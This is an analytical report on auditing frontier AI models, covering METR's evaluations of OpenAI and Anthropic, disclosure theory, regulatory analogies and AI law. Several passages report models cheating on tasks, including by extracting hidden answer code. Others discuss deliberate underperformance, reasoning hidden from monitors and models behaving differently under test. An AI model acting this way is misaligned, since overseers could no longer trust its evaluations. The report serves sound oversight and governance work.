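| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of the model, including its reasoning and output probabilities; the ability to switch filters off; written statements | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
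| AAL-2, moderate | Deeper access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; incident records; interviews across the company | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; policies that staff ignore; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Collusion between several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
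| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs on all systems; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | No one has found a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods and cryptographic weaknesses that no expert knows about |

Brundage and colleagues also give an example of what an auditor might conclude at each level, along with very uncertain estimates of cost.

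| Level | Example conclusion | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | In three weeks with API access, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Already achievable | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | The auditor reproduced the company's own ability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
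| AAL-3 | The auditor can see all major training runs, and computing records show that the company hid none above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs show that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

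These conclusions differ in subject as well as strength. The AAL-2 example is about whether the company tested its model as it said and followed its own rules. A model could pass that audit and still be dangerous if the rules were too lax. A high level such as AAL-3 therefore means that the audit's findings are probably correct, not that the model is safe.

A single assurance level for a whole audit can hide large differences in how well its findings are supported. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembles AAL-1 in its length and access. METR read some of the model's reasoning itself, but relied solely on OpenAI's statements about whether training had pushed the model to hide things in that reasoning. An auditor could avoid this by giving each important claim its own level.

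### What METR took on trust

METR published a table that paired its five key assumptions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's unverified statements. The rest of the report shows that METR had some evidence of its own for most of these assumptions.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's statements, summarised | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or otherwise make the results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant abilities; training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A review of 81 transcripts found no sign of deliberate underperformance |
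| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering | The measured abilities fit the trend from increased training; there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | The measured task length rose only from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to about 2 hours 42 minutes |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts the main results; OpenAI has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | METR tried two other ways of running the model, and both seemed to work less well |
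| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work or evaluations, and some human oversight covers any security-critical work | None reported |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour upper limit are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | METR had chosen one important figure before it saw this information |

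The evidence in the right-hand column is often weak. An automated monitor read 51 of the 81 transcripts. In an earlier test, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of deliberate underperformance. It flagged seven transcripts, all of which METR's staff judged to be false alarms. Even a perfect reader who found nothing in 81 comparable transcripts could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model reasons this way in about 1 run in 28.

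The wording of the statements also limits what can be concluded from them. "No direct pressure" leaves room for indirect pressure, for example if training rewarded clean-looking answers and the model's reasoning changed along with them. "No known evidence" could be true because nobody looked. One statement, as METR published it, is about GPT-5's reasoning, although the assumption beside it is about the newer model. METR says it received some further details, so OpenAI's original answers may have been more precise. But readers have only the summaries, and an auditor should tell them who made each statement, what that person had looked at and which version of the model the statement covers.

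OpenAI answered METR's most important questions on November 10, 2025, a day before it told METR which version of the model was final. A careful report would therefore say whether the answers also applied to the final version. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR did so and sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

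METR could test its own choices more thoroughly than it could test OpenAI's statements. Seven tasks seemed faulty, and leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The model had cheated in 14 runs, and counting those as successes gave about 3 hours 48 minutes. Making both changes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. Its conclusion therefore didn't depend on how it treated these tasks and runs.

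No similar calculation can show what happens if a developer statement is false, so METR made its conclusion conditional on the statements. People who quote a report often leave out its conditions. The auditor can make that omission harder by putting the condition in the same sentence as the finding: "If OpenAI's statement about training is true, the risk from these two dangers is low."

### When the auditor's own measurement fails

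METR's treatment of cheating determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating attempts as successes instead of failures raised the estimate more than twentyfold, from 11.3 hours to over 270. The same change had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 40%.

METR reports that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It was not clear whether to count this run as a failure or a success, because either choice assumes something about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding such runs avoided that assumption but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

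The lowest figure came from METR's standard method and had a range of 5 to 40 hours. If METR had published only that figure, readers would have seen a fairly wide margin of error but not the much larger doubt about cheating. METR refused to call any of its estimates robust, which a financial auditor would call a disclaimer on the measurement.

METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and OpenAI's own test scores, that the model would not fully automate AI research or reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This conclusion is plausible but has weaker support than the one about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One reason to measure a model directly is to find out whether it has departed from the trend, so the trend is a poor substitute when that measurement fails. The remaining evidence against a sudden jump came largely from OpenAI.

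### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

An auditor may accept a developer's conclusion and still find the argument for it inadequate. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's case that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows in more detail how a conclusion can be acceptable even when the argument for it is inadequate.

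The review covers Anthropic's February 2026 argument about Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model scored too well on most of the company's autonomous-work tests for them to be informative, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so staff who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as staff who thought it was zero.

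Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Staff were also told in the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level, which might have discouraged high estimates.

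METR's most important objection was that AI development could speed up enormously even if no model fully replaced the researchers. AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose only the direction of the research. Evidence against full automation doesn't rule this out, so even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument.

METR grades each objection as minor, significant or critical, and it graded none of these as critical. It relied on outside evidence when it agreed that the risk was very low. This evidence came from its own tests and from months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Without this evidence, METR would have asked for much more information, and it would have graded some objections as critical if that information had not been reassuring enough.

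This outside evidence came too late to support the release decision. Anthropic released the model in February and METR published its review in May, so there were months of harmless use to cite only because the model was already public. METR relied on similar evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. Neither review shows that Anthropic had enough evidence when it released the model, though both show that the model was probably safe.

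METR also wrote an updated review, reflecting corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The original risk report had said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. The updated review drops METR's objections to these two points and rates the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. It still finds the evidence inadequate, because the survey itself is still weak. METR recommended the original review but published both, which lets readers see what Anthropic changed after METR complained.

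### What a refusal shows

Developers sometimes refuse an auditor's request for evidence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed when such silence should count as bad news. Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best. Each company can prove its score at no cost but can't fake it.

If every company stayed silent, an auditor would assume each had the average score of 0.5. Any company with a better score would then gain by revealing it. The remaining silent companies would all be below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would also reveal their scores. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by revealing its score. Under these conditions, an auditor should treat silence as proof of the worst possible score.

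The conclusion changes if disclosure is costly. Suppose revealing a score costs a company c, measured on the same scale. A company at the cutoff t gains nothing either way, so t − c must equal t/2, the average score of the silent companies. Solving this gives

t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.2, every company scoring below 0.4 stays silent, so the auditor should assume that silent companies score 0.2 on average, not 0. If it costs 0.5 or more, no company gains by disclosing, so the auditor learns nothing from silence.

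A company may also have no record to show. If a share q of companies are in this position and the auditor can't tell which, the same reasoning gives a silent company an expected score of

√q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of companies have no record, there is one company without a record for every three with one. Companies with poor records benefit from the uncertainty because they look the same as companies that never kept a record.

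Both conditions are common in AI. Disclosure takes staff time and can help competitors or attackers, and developers never kept some of the records. The theory also assumes that the auditor can verify whatever the company reveals. A developer's statement doesn't meet that requirement, because a company with a bad record could make the same statement as one with a good record.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's incident records contain something serious. If developers with serious incidents would refuse to show the records 80% of the time, and others would refuse 60% of the time to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the probability to only 13%. If the auditor instead offers to read the records on the developer's premises, without taking copies, and the refusal rates fall to 70% and 10%, a refusal raises the probability to 44%. These rates are invented,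 but they show why an auditor should offer terms that an honest developer could easily accept.

A refusal is informative only to people who know about it and about the terms of the request. The auditor could record it like this:

> The auditor asked for all incident records from June to September and offered to have two people read them on site without making copies. The developer refused, citing customer confidentiality. The auditor therefore gives no opinion on how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

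For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let participating companies leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers could not have told a company that left from one that METR had never invited. The option may have made companies more willing to take part, but it also removed most of the consequences of refusing.

### Redactions and independence

A developer can also show evidence to the auditor but keep it from the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

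The redactions alone don't show whether the hidden evidence is alarming or reassuring. A company might hide a method that makes research much faster purely because it is a valuable trade secret, even though the method is also a safety concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case for rapid acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

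METR was at least able to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they can see which parts they have to take on trust.

Without such a list, a careful public summary can give a different impression from the private document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would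 have been more informative. The difference matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Companies' control over METR's publications has varied between engagements. METR let Anthropic review and edit its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the result.

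| METR's publication | The company's control over it | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text | Informally, both sides understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information; no conclusions changed |
| Review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | No redactions |
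| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Companies could redact their own non-public information, but could not block the report | Some supporting details removed without a specific notice |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
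| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted; METR could say so |

An auditor who needs a company's consent to publish may soften a draft before sending it, so the company may never have to use its veto. METR says it sometimes left unflattering claims out of the *Frontier Risk Report* when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, and pushed back on redactions only when it had strong reasons. METR stands by its conclusions, but says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected these decisions.

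METR depends on AI companies for information that nobody else can supply. It also uses substantial free access to their models, but it is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from the companies. One reader of the *Frontier Risk Report* commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms for audits so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, to receive the full report when the public gets a redacted one. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation of its research speed, but wants Congress to subpoena the company for the rest.

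Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. According to METR's *Updates*, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, and so tested claims about monitoring that outsiders would otherwise have had to take on trust. But both companies chose to admit the testers, and a company that expected a worse result could have kept them out.

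## What do regulators do when they cannot fully inspect a product?

AI auditors still depend mostly on a company's consent, but regulators in older fields have had to plan for less cooperation. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, old software stays in use after its records are lost, and governments shut inspectors out. In each case, the rules allow some substitute evidence but limit what anyone may conclude from it.

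### Bought-in devices in British nuclear plants

Many pressure sensors and relays now contain a small processor, and nuclear engineers call these smart devices. A plant operator can buy one off the shelf, but the manufacturer may treat the source code as a trade secret. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out how the operator can still justify using the device.

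The operator needs two sets of evidence. The first, "production excellence", shows that the manufacturer specified, designed and tested the device well. The second, "independent confidence-building", comes from people who didn't make the device examining the finished product, preferably with different methods. Strength in one set can reduce how much the operator needs from the other, but both have to be sound.

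When the manufacturer's process has gaps, the operator adds measures to compensate for those specific gaps. Some gaps are easy to fill. If the manufacturer has no formal staff training programme, the CVs of the people who did the work may be enough. A more serious gap may require the manufacturer to improve its design documents so that a reader can trace each requirement through development.

If the operator can't get the source code, the alternatives depend on how much the plant's safety relies on the device. Class 3 devices, the least critical, may be acceptable without the code if the operator runs a wider range of other checks, such as additional tests of the working device. For class 2, the operator should first make every reasonably practicable attempt to get the code, and statistical testing may then take its place. The guide describes no substitute for class 1, although ONR judges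 each case individually.

In statistical testing, engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. In Britain, that is also usually the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for critical software. An operator without a robust justification can claim only a failure rate of about three in ten.

Operators can't avoid this by combining several weak systems, because the same software fault might affect them all. For a given accident sequence, they should claim no better than about one failure in ten for such systems combined. If the independent examiners find many faults, the operator must correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere in the production process, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

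### Software of unknown origin in medical devices

The maker of an infusion pump may want to use a commercial operating system, or old code whose authors left no records. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls such components "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for medical use, and older software without adequate development records. It applies whether the supplier is hiding the records or never had any.

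The manufacturer first decides how much harm the software could do. Under the standard as amended in 2015, class A software can't cause unacceptable harm, while class C software could contribute to death or serious injury. When choosing a class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so it can't justify a lower class by arguing that failure is unlikely. A safeguard outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on how fast the pump delivers a drug, can lower the class.

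The manufacturer then replaces the missing history with information about how the component will be used. In the two higher classes, it writes down what the component must do and what hardware and software it needs. If the component's failure could contribute to harm, the manufacturer also checks any list of known faults the supplier has published. It records the exact version, tests the finished product with the component inside, and analyses later changes for new hazards.

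The standard doesn't ban unknown components, even from class C. Its 2015 amendment also allows for whole products that were legally on sale before anyone had evidence that they met the standard. The manufacturer compares the existing records with the requirements, studies reports from use, fills the gaps where doing so would reduce risk, and justifies continued use. METR similarly considered months of public use in its review of Claude Opus 4.6.

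### Nuclear inspectors in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors depend on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what exists and where. They maintain it with visits, seals and cameras, but they lost it in stages in Iran.

Iran stopped allowing many kinds of monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), this left a permanent gap in the agency's knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and heavy water. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites. After the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, the agency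 also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

The inspectors instead estimated that on 13 June 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. They had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg, and inferred the rest from Iran's information and the past output of its plants. The agency also published the date on which it had last verified each of Iran's commitments.

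Newer satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Such images can't show how much uranium is in a tunnel, but the agency cited the vehicle activity when it asked to inspect the tunnels.

A year after the bombing, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) repeated the June 2025 estimate. The agency wrote that it could give no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. Apart from the Bushehr power plant, it had been unable to inspect any of Iran's declared facilities, including those the bombing had not damaged.

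Without access, the agency can't conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons. It also can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material. Even if inspectors returned to every declared site, they couldn't give that assurance without the wider inspection rights that Iran withdrew in 2021. Neither conclusion is an accusation that Iran has diverted anything.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a legal right to inspect Iran's nuclear sites all along, but it can't force its way in. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of American attack (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The agency had still never inspected an enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025, and did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material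 (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). The remaining remedy was diplomatic, and four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

| Practice | What triggers the fallback | What replaces the missing evidence | What stays forbidden |
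|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear devices | Gaps in the manufacturer's process, or no source code | Compensating measures; more independent testing | Claiming high reliability without a robust case, or normally better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands with one |
| Medical software | A component not made for medical use, or without adequate records | Written requirements, lists of known faults, version records, tests of the finished product | Assuming that failure is unlikely when choosing the safety class |
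| Nuclear inspection in Iran | Loss of access or monitoring records | Dated estimates, satellite images, public information | Concluding that nobody has diverted material |

### How far do these practices fit AI models?

The British approach to missing source code works because a smart device does only a few things, its user can't add functions, and it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Engineers can learn a lot from 46,000 tests, provided they know what demands the device will face in the plant. A language model accepts almost any input, its developer may change it every few weeks, and it may behave differently when tested, so the same number of tests without a failure would support a much weaker conclusion.

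ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) examined whether the regulator's principles suit machine learning and found difficulties even with systems that stop learning before installation. Independent examiners are supposed to check the finished software completely, but a system that interprets images has far too many possible inputs for that. They are also supposed to check the software's specification, which may exist only implicitly in the training data.

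The study also found that it was unclear what either set of evidence is meant to prove. Evidence of production excellence, for example, might be meant to show that the device is safe, or only that the manufacturer worked carefully. An examiner who doesn't know which is intended can't judge how much a gap in the evidence matters. The study recommended that ONR develop principles for when examiners need to see inside a system and how to make up for a lack of access.

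Medical software practice depends on knowing the exact version of a component, which a company that builds on another company's hosted model may not know. But the rule that software must be assumed to fail applies well to AI, because it works even if the model changes or is deceptive. A hospital could ask what would happen if a model recommended the worst plausible dose, and have a simple separate program reject any dose above a fixed limit. This is harder with an agent that has broad access to a computer system, because the agent might find a way around the limit.

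The work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest match for cases where a developer or a model might be hiding something, since nuclear safeguards exist partly to catch cheating. But IAEA inspectors who return to a site can weigh the uranium there, while an auditor with access to a developer's servers can't recover what a model did last year if nobody recorded it, and can't easily rule out that someone has copied the weights. The IAEA also knows which declarations and visits it needs before concluding that declared material is in peaceful use, whereas AI auditors have no agreed list of evidence that would justify concluding that a model has no hidden aims.

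AI auditors could still copy how the agency reports. They can give the date each claim was last verified, label estimates as estimates, and list the conclusions they cannot draw because evidence is missing.

### What AI law can compel

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and keep technical documentation. The European Commission can request documents and information from these developers. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

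The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If a developer refuses access or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. An outside auditor can't use these powers unless the Commission appoints that auditor as an expert.

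A developer breaches the EU AI Act if evidence is missing because it didn't carry out a required evaluation or keep required documentation. But the Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, so a developer doesn't break the law by failing to produce evidence that no existing method can supply. The Commission would then have to judge the risk without that evidence.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). But Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, note that the code doesn't define appropriate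 access in practice, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about it.

The code lets a signatory go without an outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been assessed, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the signatory must count the lack of an outside evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the code gives no figure for how much to add. An evaluator can't compel a signatory to provide access, but the Commission can use its own powers under the Act.

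California relies on disclosure. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They normally have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state.

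If a developer has little evidence about its model, SB 53 mainly requires it to be honest about what it did. The Act gives outside evaluators no right of access, so a developer can refuse them all and still comply if it discloses that. The developer can also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for false statements, missing reports, or a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

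New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under the act, outside evaluators also need the developer's consent.

### Do these laws ask for more than anyone can check?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu argued that AI rules increasingly depend on claims that outsiders can't verify. Testing can show that a model has an ability, or how it performs on a stated measure of bias, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one.

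One study examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks for what it calls an "audit gap", the difference between the access a rule assumes evaluators have and the access they actually have. For each, it judged whether independent evaluators could check the claims involved.

| Rules | Can outsiders check the claims? | Reason given by Seth and Sankarapu |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Verify | Many of them | It mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs |
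| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Partly | Better access could help close the gap |
| California's SB 53 | No, for catastrophic risk | The claims need evidence beyond tests and documents |

The comparison has weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill, but SB 53 does contain penalties. Their measure of available access is based on agreements made in 2024 and 2025 and leaves out one-off arrangements, so it misses some of the deeper access that METR has had since.

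A more basic objection is that neither SB 53 nor the EU Act requires a developer to certify that its model has no hidden objectives. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it assessed catastrophic risk, and the EU Act requires evaluation and risk reduction. A developer with weak tests can therefore obey both laws by testing as well as current methods allow and reporting the results honestly.

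Seth and Sankarapu partly accept this, since they distinguish satisfying a law from being able to verify the underlying claim. In their detailed discussion of SB 53, they base the claims about hidden objectives on what they think would make a developer's report meaningful, rather than on the Act's wording. The objection is therefore right about what the law says, but officials and customers may still treat a legally compliant report as proof that a model is safe.

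Two of the paper's recommendations would reduce that danger with little added burden. Lawmakers could state what tests and documents can establish, and set separate standards for claims that something is absent. A regulator could then accept a test result on, say, software bugs but reject the same kind of test as proof that a model has no hidden aims.

The third recommendation is to add evidence from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer then supplies three results:

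1. A probe predicts from the model's internal activity whether a prompt asks for such help. It must score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
2. An experiment disables the parts of the model that seem responsible for refusing, and refusals fall sharply.
3. A comparison shows that this internal mechanism appeared during safety training and was not there before.

An outside verifier repeats all three on secure hardware, within a fixed computing budget, and publishes the outcome even if the results don't hold up.

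This would give useful evidence about refusals but wouldn't settle the claims that worry Seth and Sankarapu most. Their pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can decide using held-back test cases, and it is hard to see how "the model has no hidden objectives" could qualify. The 0.95 threshold is also less reassuring than it looks. It draws on a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. But in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, probes also reacted to harmless habits in honest models.

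Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their plan is that it might replace one kind of weak evidence with another that only looks more scientific. They answer that agreement between three methods is harder to fake than one good score. That is true if the methods can fail separately, but a developer might affect all three by training a model to display the expected internal pattern, a risk they acknowledge. If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers must support. This fallback is sensible, and lawmakers could adopt it without waiting for the pilot.

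### Giving auditors access safely

Developers that refuse deeper access to a model often cite security. The risk is real, because a thief could use an auditor's laptop or password to reach the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to identify the risks of each kind of access. Google supported the study, and its risk ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements.

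| What the auditor can do | Risks rated high | Some suggested protections |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Getting round the model's safeguards | Limited testing periods; agreed rules for reporting weaknesses |
| Read the weights or internal activity | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure hardware; a workspace that doesn't allow data to leave |
| Change the model, including by fine-tuning | Tampering; removal of safeguards; harmful use; lasting unauthorised access | Training in an isolated environment; passwords that expire automatically |
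| See the training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere; accidental exposure | Access only to the data needed; secure storage |

Changing the model carries the most risk, but further training was one of the most useful things auditors could do in the experiments with planted flaws. Fine-tuning through an API avoids much of this conflict between risk and usefulness if the developer gives the auditor an isolated copy and deletes it afterwards.

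Some protections could weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log auditors' sessions and review patterns in their queries. This would help catch someone trying to copy the model, but the developer would also see the auditor's tests and could train its next model to pass them. Signatories to the EU code promise not to train on evaluators' test runs without permission. For stronger protection, an auditor could run the most sensitive tests on secure hardware that hides them from the developer.

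Trials of such arrangements so far include METR's visits to OpenAI and Schnabl and colleagues' prototype on secure hardware. Apollo Research has also announced a pilot of embedded evaluators. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models.

Seth and Sankarapu's pilot is still a plan. They think secure hardware can already handle the simpler checks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full checks on models above about 405 billion would cost too much. Auditors would also need to compare the model with a copy from before its safety training, which a company may not want to share. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could send the EU a certificate from a 72-hour audit on secure hardware.

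On-site visits don't require better hardware, and they can let regulators examine evidence that a developer has but won't send out. Inspectors can't recover what the developer has deleted or made unusable, such as the deactivated model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California's five-year retention rule would not have helped, because it covers the full text of redacted documents, not models or their logs.

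## What may be deployed on weaker evidence?

A developer that can't get stronger evidence about a model could restrict its release instead of withholding it or offering it to everyone. For example, it could offer the model to a few hundred customers for three months and give the model no internet access. A restricted release needs less evidence because a hidden flaw in the model would do less harm.

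### A worked example

Suppose a full release is worth 50 units and costs 1,000 if the model has a serious hidden flaw. A small, reversible release is worth only 10, but costs only 20 if the model is flawed. If p is the probability of a flaw, the expected value of the full release is

50 − 1,000p,

and the expected value of the small one is

10 − 20p.

In the earlier example of an auditor who starts at 10%, a pass lowers p to 1.1% if the test is strong and to 9.1% if it is weak.

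| Probability of a flaw after a pass | Full release | Small release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (strong test) | 39 | 9.8 |
| 9.1% (weak test) | −41 | 8.2 |

The model passed in both cases, but only the strong test justifies a full release. A full release and a small release are equally good when p is about 4.1%. The small release remains better than no release until p reaches 50%.

The result depends just as much on the cost of a flaw, which is usually harder to estimate than the probability.

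| Cost of a flaw in a full release | Value of full release at 1.1% | Value of full release at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 39 | −41 |
| 4,000 | 6 | −314 |
| 10,000 | −60 | −859 |

After the strong test, full release is the better choice only if the harm from a flaw would be below about 3,660. After the weak test, the threshold is 460. An assessor who estimates the harm at 1,000 when it is really 4,000 would therefore wrongly choose full release after the strong test. If the danger is that a model might help someone start an epidemic, nobody can estimate the harm to within a factor of four.

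The small release is less sensitive to this estimate, but only while its restrictions hold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flawed model gets past them and does the full 1,000 units of harm. The average harm from a flaw then rises from 20 to 118, and at 9.1% the small release has a slightly negative expected value. A developer that relies on restrictions to make up for weak evidence about its model therefore needs good evidence about the restrictions. This evidence is often easier to get, because engineers can attack a permission system as often as they like and it won't behave better when it is being tested.

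### Restrictions that make up for weak evidence

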